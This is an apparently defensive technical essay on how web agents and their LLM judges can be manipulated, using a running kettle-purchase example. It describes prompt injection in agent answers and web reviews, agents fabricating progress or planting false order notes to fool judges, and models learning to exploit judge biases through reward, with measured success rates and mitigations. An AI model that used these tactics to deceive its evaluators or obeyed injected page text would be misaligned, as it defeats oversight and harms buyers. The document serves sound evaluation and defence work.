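A locked judge prompt stops an agent from rewriting the rubric, but the agent's text can still influence how the judge applies it. The judge bases its verdict on a single input that contains both its instructions and the agent's text. An operating system can block a program from writing to a protected file, but a language model has no comparable way to stop one part of its input from changing how it treats another.

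The agent's text can influence the judge by telling it how to score the run or by misreporting what happened, for example by saying that the agent ordered the £29 kettle when it ordered the £35 one. An honest message to the buyer would not include instructions to the judge, so an operator can at least look for them. False reports are harder to remove, because the judge needs a report to assess and a false one can look exactly like a true one.

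### Instructions in the agent's answer

For some of its tasks, WebArena asks a language model whether the agent's answer matches the expected one. Wang and colleagues point out that the answer enters the judge's input unmarked, so an agent can phrase it as guidance on how to grade. One call to the judge decides the whole task, so a single successful injection earns a full pass. Wang et al. didn't measure how often this works, because their exploit used a stand-in judge.

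*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a test of four injection strategies against judges, covering five models and four tasks. The simplest was a direct order to override the instructions. The most sophisticated used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters an attack text and keeps the versions that work best. This strategy succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts against Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The survey also cites attacks by Raina and colleagues that used optimization and succeeded 89% to 99% of the time.

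These results come from determined attackers, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would fare against a current frontier judge. An attacker that searches this way also needs many verdicts from the judge or a similar model. Limiting submissions can keep it from getting them during a test, but training by design gives the agent many verdicts.

### Delimiters, roles and filters

The obvious defence is to mark where the agent's text begins and ends, and to tell the judge to treat everything between the markers as material to score. The operator can also put the rubric in a separate message with a higher-priority role. An agent that can predict the closing marker can write it and continue as if it were the operator, but using a random marker for each call prevents this. Even when the markers are intact, the judge may still follow instructions in the agent's text.

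Wang and colleagues include delimiters in their checklist for benchmark designers, but they didn't test how much protection delimiters give. The layout of the prompt does matter. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a benchmark of judges under attack, found that robustness varied substantially between prompt templates and that Alibaba's commercial platform, PAI, was also vulnerable. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the choice of template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points in a comparison of 15 attacks and 12 models. An operator should therefore test attacks on the exact template and judge it plans to use.

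The same checklist recommends removing or escaping text that looks like an instruction. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a thesis, describes how attackers get around such filters by rewording malicious text until the detector gives it a low score, while keeping its effect. A filter can also delete honest work, such as a report to the buyer in which the agent quotes an instruction injected into the shop's website.

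None of these measures helps against false testimony, because a judge can believe a false statement that is correctly marked as the agent's.

### Changing only the agent's reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) studies false testimony in isolation. It uses 800 web-agent trajectories on 659 tasks, including shopping, booking and looking up information. Of these, 300 come from AgentRewardBench, a public collection with success labels, and the other 500 are new recordings of agents built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-405B.

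Each step of a trajectory contained an observation (such as a screenshot), the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and an action. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in five ways, while the observations and actions stayed the same. Any consistent change in the verdicts therefore had to come from the rewritten reasoning.

| Manipulation | What the rewritten reasoning does |
| --- | --- |
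| Competence boosting | Describes the same steps in a confident tone |
| Reflective reasoning | Describes the same steps as slow and careful deliberation |
| Progress fabrication | Claims progress that never happened |
| Environment blaming | Blames mistakes on invented faults in the website |
| Task reinterpretation | Redefines the task so that the agent's actions seem to fit it |

In one task, the agent had to find a hot-spring package starting on 30 March, but it clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, failed the run because of this error. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that it had selected 30 March and that the site had confirmed the date, the same judge passed the run, although the record still showed that the agent had clicked 31 March.

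Across nine judges, progress fabrication did the most damage, raising the false-pass rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. A confident tone alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and reflective reasoning had relatively little effect. The table shows four of the judges. F1 combines precision and recall into one measure of accuracy, and the last column gives the increase when the judge prompt warned against trusting the agent's reasoning.

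| Judge | F1, original reasoning | False-pass rate, original reasoning | Increase from fabricated progress | Increase with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.81 | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its robustness. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had almost the same F1, but fabricated progress raised GPT-4o's false-pass rate more than three times as much as Claude's.

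Difficulty in reading screenshots doesn't fully explain the errors either. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, fabricated progress still raised GPT-4o's false-pass rate by 17.5 points. In the cases they examined, judges accepted claims that the agent's actions contradicted, or treated effort and partial progress as completion.

The labels are a weak point. GPT-5 labelled the 500 new runs, and its labels matched those of one human annotator on a sample of 50 tasks. But the scores reported for two other models on that sample imply that it contained at most four successes, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises a successful run. The comparison of results before and after rewriting is less sensitive to this problem because it uses the same labels both times.

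The experiment also doesn't show how often agents mislead judges, since a separate model wrote the false reasoning on request. A smaller test came closer to normal use. Two agents based on GPT-5-mini attempted the same 50 web tasks, one with instructions to report problems plainly and the other with instructions to sound confident and play problems down. Both completed nearly the same share of tasks, but the confident agent's judged success rate exceeded its true rate by 19.6 percentage points with GLM-4.1V as the judge and 22.9 with GPT-4o.

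### The effect on a reported score

A benchmark's reported pass rate depends on how often the agent succeeds and on both of the judge's error rates. If p is the share of runs that really succeed, then

observed pass rate = p × true-pass rate + (1 − p) × false-pass rate,

where the true-pass rate is the share of successful runs that the judge passes.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, and the judge passes 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. The observed success rate is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34%. If the agent's persuasive reasoning raises the false-pass rate from 10% to 35%, the observed rate becomes 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 51.5%, although the agent completes no more tasks than before. An agent that reported honestly would have to succeed in about 52% of its runs to get the same score.

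The share of failed runs among the passes also rises, from about a fifth before the change to almost half after it. A training algorithm that used these verdicts would therefore reinforce nearly as many failures as successes.

Persuasive reasoning inflates an agent's score by (1 − p) times the increase in the judge's false-pass rate, where p is the agent's true success rate. Weak agents therefore gain the most. A 25-point increase in the false-pass rate adds 22.5 points to the score of an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs, but only 2.5 points to the score of one that succeeds in 90%. Persuasive reasoning can therefore narrow the gap in scores between weak and strong agents.

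The rates measured in *Gaming the Judge* show that fabricated progress inflates scores much more with some judges than with others. If 30% of runs succeed and the agent fabricates progress in every failed run, the share of all runs that GPT-4o passes would rise from 48% to 67%, but the share that o4-mini passes would rise only from about 29% to 34%. This assumes that each judge still passes the same share of successful runs.

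### Warnings, rubrics and more votes

The warning in the table told judges to base their decisions on the actions and screenshots. It helped every judge shown, but had very little effect on Pixtral-12B, the most vulnerable. The researchers also tried WebJudge, which first lists the key points a successful run must satisfy. Its effect was less consistent, and several judges still had double-digit increases under both measures.

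The next approach was to sample several verdicts from the same judge and take the majority. Voting works well when errors are independent. If each of five votes had an independent 35% chance of passing a failed run, a majority would pass it only about 24% of the time. But if the same false claims fool the judge every time, more votes make no difference.

The results look closer to the second case. Going from 4 votes to 32 reduced the increase in GPT-4o's false-pass rate from nearly 93% to about 84%. These must be relative increases, because a rate that starts at 29% can't rise by 93 points. On that reading, the extra 28 votes lowered the false-pass rate from about 56% to 54%. Voting helped more against a confident tone, where it cut GPT-4o's increase from roughly 23% to 15%.

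A panel of different models might do better, but only if the models make different mistakes. In the test with two agents, the confident one misled both GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Requiring every judge to pass a run would lower the false-pass rate, but more honest runs would also fail.

Longer reasoning helped somewhat. Raising Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning limit from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens cut the increase caused by fabricated progress from roughly 36% to 22%. When the researchers raised the limit further, the benefit against a confident tone shrank.

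### Withholding the agent's reasoning

The operator can also remove the reasoning from the judge's input. This eliminates every manipulation in *Gaming the Judge*, but makes it harder for the judge to tell why the agent took each action. Removing the original, honest reasoning lowered the true-pass rate of many judges, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. The strongest mitigations, including this one, made judges reverse correct failure verdicts up to 30 to 40% less often, but also lowered the true-pass rate by 10 to 20 points. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such measures mostly make a judge stricter, without making it better at telling real progress from fake.

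Whether to withhold the agent's reasoning from the judge depends on how often agents fabricate progress. With o4-mini and a 30% success rate, withholding it loses 3.9 points of correct passes (0.30 × 13). Showing it would add 5.3 points of false passes (0.70 × 7.5) if agents fabricated progress in every failed run. If the two errors matter equally, withholding is worthwhile only when agents fabricate progress in more than about three quarters of their failed runs. In training, where a false pass does more harm, an operator may accept the loss at a lower rate of fabrication.

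OpenAI recommends withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders for a different purpose, which is to keep models from learning to evade monitoring of their chains of thought. The recommendation appears in guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines don't cover the deployment of finished models.

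If reasoning affects the reward, a model may learn to write whatever reasoning the grader favours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that monitors can more easily catch a model that states its intention to cheat than one that leaves it out. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its findings don't affect the reward.

This rule needs a technical check as well as a policy. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses how graders accidentally read chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. An operator can reduce the risk of accidental exposure by having code assemble the judge's input from a list of permitted fields and by logging exactly what each judge received.

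Withholding the agent's reasoning from the judge also leaves the agent other ways to influence the judge. In the kettle task, the judge has to read the agent's closing message to decide whether it is truthful, and the agent can make the same false claims there.

### Fixed fields, recorded state and code

Another option is to give the judge less free text. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring extracted features, such as specific claims or sequences of actions, instead of whole trajectories. The kettle agent could fill in a form with the product number, price and delivery date. If each field accepts only a number, a date or an item from a list, the agent has nowhere to write an instruction to the judge.

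The protection weakens if the form has a free-text field, or if a second language model fills in the form from the agent's message. In the second case, the agent can try to instruct that model, although the form still limits what the model can pass on. The form doesn't prevent false claims, so the scoring service has to compare each entry with recorded state. If the agent claims that the kettle will arrive on Thursday, code can check this against the operator's delivery table.

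*Gaming the Judge* calls for judges that verify claims against evidence, but doesn't test one. Its results suggest that providing the evidence isn't enough, because the judges already had the actions and screenshots. Checking each claim separately, with code where possible, would probably work better than asking for one verdict on the whole run.

Checking an agent's claims against records works only if the infrastructure writes those records, since an agent that can alter a transcript can create evidence for its own claims. Some claims also have no matching record. For example, a log can show that the agent opened three product pages, but not that it compared them properly.

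Code can replace the judge wherever the condition is exact. If an agent orders the £35 kettle instead of the £29 one, it can't change the kettle verifier's result by claiming otherwise in its closing message. But code can also be wrong, as the weak string matching in WebArena shows, and it can't easily be used to check whether a free-form explanation would mislead the buyer.

The kettle evaluator should therefore require the database check to pass before the judge's verdict counts. Suppose the database check rejects 80% of failed runs and no successful ones, and persuasive text leads the judge to pass 35% of the remaining failures. The combined false-pass rate is then 0.20 × 0.35 = 7%, and the observed pass rate in the earlier example is about 32% instead of 51.5%. The judge can still wrongly pass a dishonest report, but a run that places the wrong order fails regardless of the judge's verdict.

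### How training finds a judge's biases

An agent can learn to manipulate a judge without planning to. If certain phrases raise the agent's scores, training will favour those phrases whether or not the work improves. Operators rarely see this clearly, because a real judge has many overlapping biases and nobody knows the true quality of every answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known bias to a judge. Their training environment, CHERRL, computes

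J_biased = J_unbiased + α × b,

where J_unbiased is the ordinary judge's score, b is 1 if a second judge detects the chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. If the biased score rises while the ordinary score stalls or falls, the model is exploiting the bonus.

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical questions from HealthBench. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The bonus rewarded specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the model's own answer. Each run used one of these four biases on one of the two task sets, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in those tasks for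 the model to discover them in time.

In the six successful cases, the model found some biases much sooner than others. To explain this, the researchers measured how often the rewarded feature already appeared alongside good answers during the first 60 training steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
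| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of tasks, the model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers. Training on the real task reinforced the feature along with the good answers, so it became more common before the bonus had much effect. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the order was the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the biases a model finds first may be the hardest for a reviewer to notice, because the same features often appear in good work.

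Self-praise took longest to appear, but rewarding it seriously hurt performance. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, but fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The results show that a model can learn to recommend its own work through reward alone. However, the researchers chose a large, consistent bonus, so it's unclear how quickly a model would exploit a judge's natural biases.

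CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, because its reference values show roughly when exploitation began. The researchers built a detection agent that compares early and late outputs without seeing the bonus. Its best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when exploitation began fell outside the reference intervals by only 11 steps in total. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, probably because a phrase can look harmless when its growing frequency isn't visible.

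### Judges hardened against gaming

*Gaming the Judge* did not test judges trained on examples of manipulation, leaving that to future work. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) report a related result with older models. As they trained models to write summaries that a GPT-4 judge preferred, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. Hardened judges reduced the share of gamed outputs by only about a third, from 19.2% to 12.4%.

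Akter and colleagues also propose a way to detect such gaming. They change an output's format while preserving its meaning, change its content while preserving the format, and see which change lowers the score more. Their statistic is

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where each Δ is the average drop in score and ε is a small constant. A high value suggests that the judge is rewarding presentation. They describe G as lying between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither drop is negative. In their own example of gaming, the drops are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives about 1.6.

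With the GPT-4 judge, the combined detection system found 78.6% of all gaming cases, and 74.2% of the outputs it flagged were real cases. Precision fell to 65.9% when attackers knew how the stress test worked. The test targets presentation, so it could miss a plain sentence that falsely says the agent ordered the right kettle, and catching that requires checking the order.

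## Web pages as untrusted input to the agent and the judge

When a judge scores a web task, the trajectory it reads includes the pages the agent opened as well as the agent's own words. Sellers, reviewers and advertisers wrote much of the text on those pages. Any of them can write text addressed to the agent, and the judge may also read whatever the agent opens.

### From a page's authors to the score

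The kettle shop is a copy that the operator runs, so at first it contains only what the operator put there. But filling it with listings and reviews from a real shop brings in text written by strangers, and advertisements may still load from another company's server.

| Content | Who writes it | How the agent receives it | How the judge receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product text and photos | The seller | On search and product pages | In the recorded pages |
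| Reviews and ratings | Any customer, including the agent | On the product page | In the recorded pages, if the agent opened them |
| Advertisements | An outside company | On any page, possibly different at each visit | In the recorded pages |
| Order notes | The buyer, so here the agent | As a box to fill in at checkout | On the order page, laid out like the shop's own text |

The agent's software converts each page into one or more formats before the model sees it. HTML is the page's source code, including comments and hidden elements. The accessibility tree is the outline of headings, text and buttons that a browser builds for screen readers. A screenshot shows roughly what a person would see. White text on a white background is invisible in a screenshot but usually present in the other two formats. A comment in the source appears only in the HTML, and words added to a product photo appear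 only in the screenshot.

The judge may not get the web page in the same format as the agent. For example, the agent might read the accessibility tree and obey an instruction written in white text on a white background, while the judge works from screenshots, where that text is invisible. The judge would then find no apparent cause for the agent's detour and attribute it to poor skill.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for prompt injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators wrote 80.6% of them, 17.6% were in content that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user posts such as comments. Many were meant to disrupt AI crawlers or keep them away, and most were not visible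 to a person reading the page.

The 1.8% figure for users is probably too low for a shop, because Common Crawl misses much of the content behind logins and a search for known phrases finds only explicit injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started mainly from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. Some of the team work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. In their finished benchmark, about a quarter of the injections are in user-generated content and more than a fifth are in shared documents. Those shares depend on how the team selected pages, but they suggest that reviews deserve more attention than the 1.8% figure implies.

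### A page that diverts the agent

Suppose a review tells shopping assistants that the £29 kettle has been recalled and that they should order the £35 one. An agent that believes the review fails the database check, even if it compared prices and dates correctly. The score now depends on the agent's susceptibility to injection as well as its skill. If diverted runs always fail, and diversion is equally likely on easy and hard tasks, then

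observed pass rate = s × (1 − a),

where s is the pass rate on clean pages and a is the share of runs that the page diverts. An agent that passes 80% of clean tasks but is diverted in 30% of runs scores 56%. A less skilled agent that passes 60% and is never diverted scores 60%, and so ranks higher. That ranking may be right for someone choosing an agent for the open web, but it is misleading as a measure of shopping skill. An operator who wants to know both has to measure them separately.

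Lack of skill can also make an agent look resistant. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built StakeBench, a set of attacks on shopping agents that uses the shop from WebArena. In one test, they varied how far from the injected text an agent started. The attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs that began at the injection and 70.8% of those that began at the shop's home page. They attribute the gap to agents that went wrong before reaching the injection. A more capable agent would reach it more often, so its measured vulnerability could rise even if it were no more likely to follow the injection once there.

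In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026), injections succeeded against LLaMA 4 Maverick only 17% of the time, a lower rate than for four of the other five models. But LLaMA 4 Maverick also completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, while the others completed 61% to 89%.

An agent diverted by an attack may also pass the verifier. In StakeBench, attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of the runs, while the user's own task went wrong in fewer than a fifth. One of these attacks persuades the agent to change the delivery address. The kettle verifier checks for exactly one order, for the £29 kettle, so it would pass that order even if it were being sent to a stranger. Another attack persuades the agent to post the buyer's name and address in a public review, which doesn't change the orders table.

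How often a task still counts as completed after an attack depends partly on its wording. In some StakeBench tasks, the user allowed the agent to buy an alternative if the reviews recommended one, so buying the attacker's product still counted as completing the task. The kettle buyer's conditions are exact, so the same attack would cause a visible failure. The verifier would still miss address changes and posted reviews unless it checked for them. In training, passing such a run also rewards the agent for obeying the review.

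### Page text that reaches the judge

A reviewer can put text into the judge's input without the agent's cooperation. The text enters when the agent opens the page, even if the agent ignores it.

Real web pages already contain instructions for models that rate things. Khodayari and colleagues found 502 injections that demanded a positive review and 48 that promoted a job candidate, some by telling a screening model to award top marks. A benchmark judge that reads such a page is in a similar position to the screening model, even though the injections weren't written with benchmark judges in mind.

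There is little direct evidence of how often page text changes a judge's verdict on a web agent. StakeBench provides some indirect evidence. Its judge, GPT-5, labeled whether attacks had succeeded in trajectories full of injections, and its labels agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time. This is mildly reassuring, but the injections were aimed at a shopping agent, not the judge, and the judge's instructions included the injected text and the attacker's goal, which an ordinary judge wouldn't be given.

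Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on real web pages containing injected instructions, but only asked them to summarize the pages. The test is therefore a weak guide to agents, which click and type, but perhaps a better one to judges, which read pages and write about them. The smallest models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, and the two closed-source models did so in 0.6%. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

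Chen and colleagues saw the same gap between recognising an injection and resisting it. They gave models each page twice, once asking whether it contained an injection and once assigning a task. In about 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the separate test. A judge that can recognise injections when asked may therefore still follow one while scoring a run.

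A page can also stop the judge from giving a verdict. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 whether pages contained injections, it declined to answer for 25% to 30% of them, although half of the pages were clean. Such a refusal has to be counted as a failure or as "no valid score". Counting it as a failure penalises an honest agent for opening a page that triggers a refusal, while recording no valid score may lead to a rerun in which the same page triggers another refusal.

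During training, text on a web page can raise the judge's score in the same way as stock phrases that the judge favours. If an agent shopping for a kettle scores higher on runs where it opens a particular review, it learns to open that review, whether or not the review helps it choose a kettle.

### Text the agent leaves on the site

An agent that can type into a site can turn its own words into page content. Suppose the kettle agent orders the £35 model and writes in the order note that the shop is out of the £29 model and has supplied the more expensive one at the same price. The order page displays the note beneath the shop's logo. When the judge checks the agent's report against a screenshot of that page, the note looks like confirmation from the shop.

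This gets around some of the defences against false testimony. Removing the agent's reasoning from the judge's input has no effect, because the note reaches the judge as an observation. Telling the judge to rely on screenshots makes the problem worse, because the false claim is in the screenshot.

Agents do write this kind of text, at least when attacked. Several StakeBench attacks succeed only if the agent posts something, such as the buyer's shipping details or a low rating with invented safety warnings. The benchmark measures harm to buyers, sellers and the shop, so it doesn't test how the posts would affect a judge.

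The text may also stay on the page after the run ends. The next agent and the next judge then see a review that an earlier agent posted, and nothing on the page shows that an agent under test wrote it.

### Attack rates for web agents

An attack success rate is normally the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for web agents range from below 1% to above 95%, mostly because researchers chose different goals, injections and numbers of attempts.

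| Test | Systems | Injections | What counts as success | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 13 models writing summaries, with no browser actions | Real, unchanged | The model follows the injection instead of summarising | 3.9% on plain text, 1.1% on HTML |
| Korgul and colleagues (TRAP) | Browser agents on six models, on copies of six well-known sites | Written for the test | One click on the injected link or button | 13% (GPT-5) to 43% (DeepSeek-R1) |
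| Wang and colleagues (StakeBench) | NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Written for the test | The agent carries out the harmful action | 42% to 69% |
| Chen and colleagues, original text | Agents on seven models, in a sandbox | Mostly real, unchanged | A goal fixed in advance, checked from the answer, the sandbox's state or both | 0.5% to 4.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, adapted text | The same seven | Rewritten after each failure | The same goal, within 64 attempts | 31% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 95% (Kimi K2) |

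Injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 13% of cases in TRAP and in 42% or 53% in StakeBench, depending on the browser agent. Most TRAP injections try to lure the agent to an unrelated site, while StakeBench tasks often tell the agent to consult the reviews, which contain the injection. The gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is three or four times as vulnerable in shops. Injections are much more likely to succeed when they resemble the task. In StakeBench, attacks that promoted a product from the category the user wanted succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs, compared with 28% to 31% for attacks that promoted a product from another category.

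Small changes to an injection can make it much more effective. In a controlled comparison on three models, Korgul and colleagues found that an injected button worked in 46% to 66% of runs and a link in 6% to 9%. A shop that strips buttons out of reviews would have blocked the button version. On a copy of Google Calendar, slightly rewording the injection to mention the user's task raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 18.6%, though the sample was small.

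The rates for adapted text can't be compared with the others because they count a task as a success if any of up to 64 attempts worked. Repetition alone can raise such a rate substantially. With 64 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the attacker would succeed on 47% of tasks. The actual attempts weren't independent, since each rewrite drew on the earlier failures.

Even two figures from the same paper may not match. Unchanged injections met the fixed goal on 2.05% of Claude Sonnet 5's tasks. Another test compared how often agents recognised injections with how often they resisted them. In that test, a GPT-5.4 judge decided whether an agent had followed the injection, and Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed it on 19.74% of pages. The two tests used different samples and definitions of success. An agent can follow part of an instruction without achieving the attacker's goal.

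Comparisons within a single test are safer. Attacks with adapted text succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five models. The attacks most relevant to the kettle task had to change the state of an application, as an order does. They succeeded on 7.9% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 28.5% against GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are the most recent models in the table that faced a determined attacker, since TRAP and StakeBench used models from 2025 and the adaptive attacks didn't target GPT-6 Astra.

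An operator who runs a private copy of a shop will rarely encounter natural injections, and most of them seem to fail. The success rates of adaptive attacks matter more if someone has a reason to keep trying, as a seller on the live web might. Training can also produce repeated attempts without a human attacker, because an agent that writes to the site gets a new score after every run.

### Reading orders from the database

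The verifier should query the shop's database through its own read-only account to find out what the agent bought. If it used the agent's browser session, the agent could leave the session logged in to another account or on a misleading page. If it used the shop's order page, it would also read the order note. A query can select the product number, quantity, price, payment status and delivery address, and leave out all free-text fields.

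The same access lets the verifier check for harm. It can compare the run's changes to the database with those an honest purchase makes: one new order with its payment record, one fewer kettle in stock and an empty basket. It then fails the run if it finds a new review, a second address or an edited profile. The operator has to exempt harmless changes such as page-view counters, and a narrow list of permitted changes may fail an agent for something like saving the kettle to a wish list while comparing products.

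Querying the database directly works only on sites whose database the operator controls, which excludes almost every shop that people use. On a live site, the operator can log in to the buyer's account from another machine after the run, or read the confirmation email in a mailbox that the agent can't open. Both checks are weaker than a direct query because they rely on text that the shop, and sometimes the agent, helped write. A direct query also skips the page a buyer would see, so if the order exists but the shop displayed an error, the query would still indicate success.

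### Labelling text by author

Some judgments, such as whether the agent described the kettle fairly, require page text. The scoring service can label each piece of text it gives the judge with its author (shop, seller, customer or agent). The shop's database usually records who submitted a review. For everything else, the infrastructure can log what the agent types into forms and mark that text wherever it reappears. In the earlier example, the judge would receive the claim about the £29 kettle as an order note by the agent rather than as part of a page with the shop's logo.

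Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of structure helps. Khodayari and colleagues gave models the same injected pages in several formats. The models followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text, which removes all signs of where a passage came from, and 1.1% in a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The rate for HTML was also 1.1%, but about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors because many pages were too long for the model. The snapshot had few such errors, so it is the fairer comparison with plain text.

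The benefit may depend on the injection being hidden. Most injections in that study were placed where no reader would look, and the markup showed this. Korgul and colleagues put theirs in ordinary visible fields, such as posts and event descriptions, and found very little difference between screenshots, accessibility trees and HTML. A review that looks like any other needs an explicit label.

Labels on a page's text don't cover its pictures. A small StakeBench experiment added false promotional claims to the photo of one pack of Diet Pepsi and left all the text unchanged. Agents then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. A screenshot also combines different authors' words in one image, so a judge that needs labels has to work from text fields instead. It then can't assess what the agent saw, such as a delivery date partly covered by a banner.

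Giving the same labels to the agent would make the task easier than the real one, because real shops don't tag each sentence with its author. An operator who wants to measure behaviour on ordinary sites should label the text only for the judge.

### Resets and restricted destinations

The operator restores the shop to the same starting state before each run so that one agent's text doesn't reach the next. The reset has to cover uploaded files, search indexes and cached pages as well as the database, since a deleted review may survive in a cache. Chen and colleagues return their sandbox to a fixed checkpoint before every attempt, which also ensures that each new injection is tested under the same conditions. Simultaneous runs each need their own copy of the shop, because a reset between runs doesn't stop two agents on the same site from reading each other's text.

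A shop that restarts every hour has no history unless the operator writes one into the starting state. Without that history, the shop can't be used to test whether an agent handles a return from last month or notices that a seller's reviews have recently turned bad.

An allowlist restricts the agent's browser to approved addresses, which stops an injection from sending the agent to a site where the attacker controls everything it reads next. Korgul and colleagues treat the first click towards such a site as the critical boundary, and an allowlist would have blocked the redirection in all 948 of their successful attacks. It would have blocked few if any of the StakeBench attacks, which take place inside the shop through its reviews, baskets and address forms.

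An allowlist can also hide the agent's mistake. An agent that clicks a malicious link and gets an error page may go back, order the right kettle and pass. The infrastructure should therefore log blocked requests, so that the operator can distinguish an agent that ignored the link from one that clicked it and was blocked. An allowlist reduces realism most for tasks that need the wider web. An agent confined to one site can't look for an independent review of the kettle or compare two shops, as a buyer might.

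### Recorded pages, site copies and the live web

Tests on live sites are hard to repeat. Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the injected pages from their crawl about three months later, in January 2026, and about a third of the injections in the pages' HTML had disappeared. Some had been in listings or forms that had since changed. A site can also recognise an automated browser and show it something different, so two agents may get different pages from the same address on the same day. If one agent passes and another fails, the operator can't be sure they faced the same task.

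A recorded page is the same for every agent. The operator can inspect it before the test, remove injections or keep them deliberately, and give the judge exactly what the agent saw. But a recording contains only the responses to requests made while it was recorded. If the kettle agent types a new search or sorts by a different column, it gets nothing back. It also can't place an order, so recordings suit tasks that end in an answer better than tasks that end in a purchase.

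Recordings of real pages also raise privacy problems. Chen and colleagues kept each injection unchanged but had a model replace the names, brands and contact details around it with invented ones.

A working copy of a site, such as WebArena's shop or the copies used in TRAP, lies between the two. The agent can search, fill a basket and check out, and the operator can reset the site and query its database, so most of the protections above need such a copy. However, a copy leaves out much of what makes the live web difficult, including changing advertisements, cookie banners, sites that block automated visitors and pages that treat AI agents differently from people. A high score on the copied shop is good evidence that an agent can complete a purchase under those conditions, but weaker evidence that it could do so on a site it has never seen.

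The kettle operator should probably take training rewards and the main score from the copy, and run a smaller number of tasks on live shops, stopping before payment. Those live runs have no database check, so the operator should report them separately and have people review a sample.

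## Regression tests for prompt injection in web environments

A web agent can become easier to attack even if nobody changes its defences. A new version of the model may rely more on reviews, or a browser update may start passing on hidden text that the browser used to drop. An injection regression test can catch such changes. The operator stores a set of injection cases, reruns them after each change and compares the results with the previous ones.

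### What a test case contains

BrowseSafe++, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, consists of 38,675 pairs of pages. The two pages in each pair have the same user task and expected answer, and differ only in that one contains an injection. A kettle test case built this way would have five parts.

| Part | In the kettle task |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Order the cheapest kettle under £40 that arrives by Friday |
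| Clean page | The £29 kettle's product page, with ordinary reviews |
| Attacked page | The same page, plus one review that tells shopping assistants to buy the £35 kettle |
| Attacker's goal | An order for the £35 kettle in the shop's database |
| Known verdicts | Recorded runs that a person has checked, each with the score a correct judge would give it |

The clean page shows how often the agent fails without an attack. If the agent wrongly buys the £35 kettle on both pages, the injection may not be the cause. For the same reason, *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent doesn't make the same mistake in a run without the injection.

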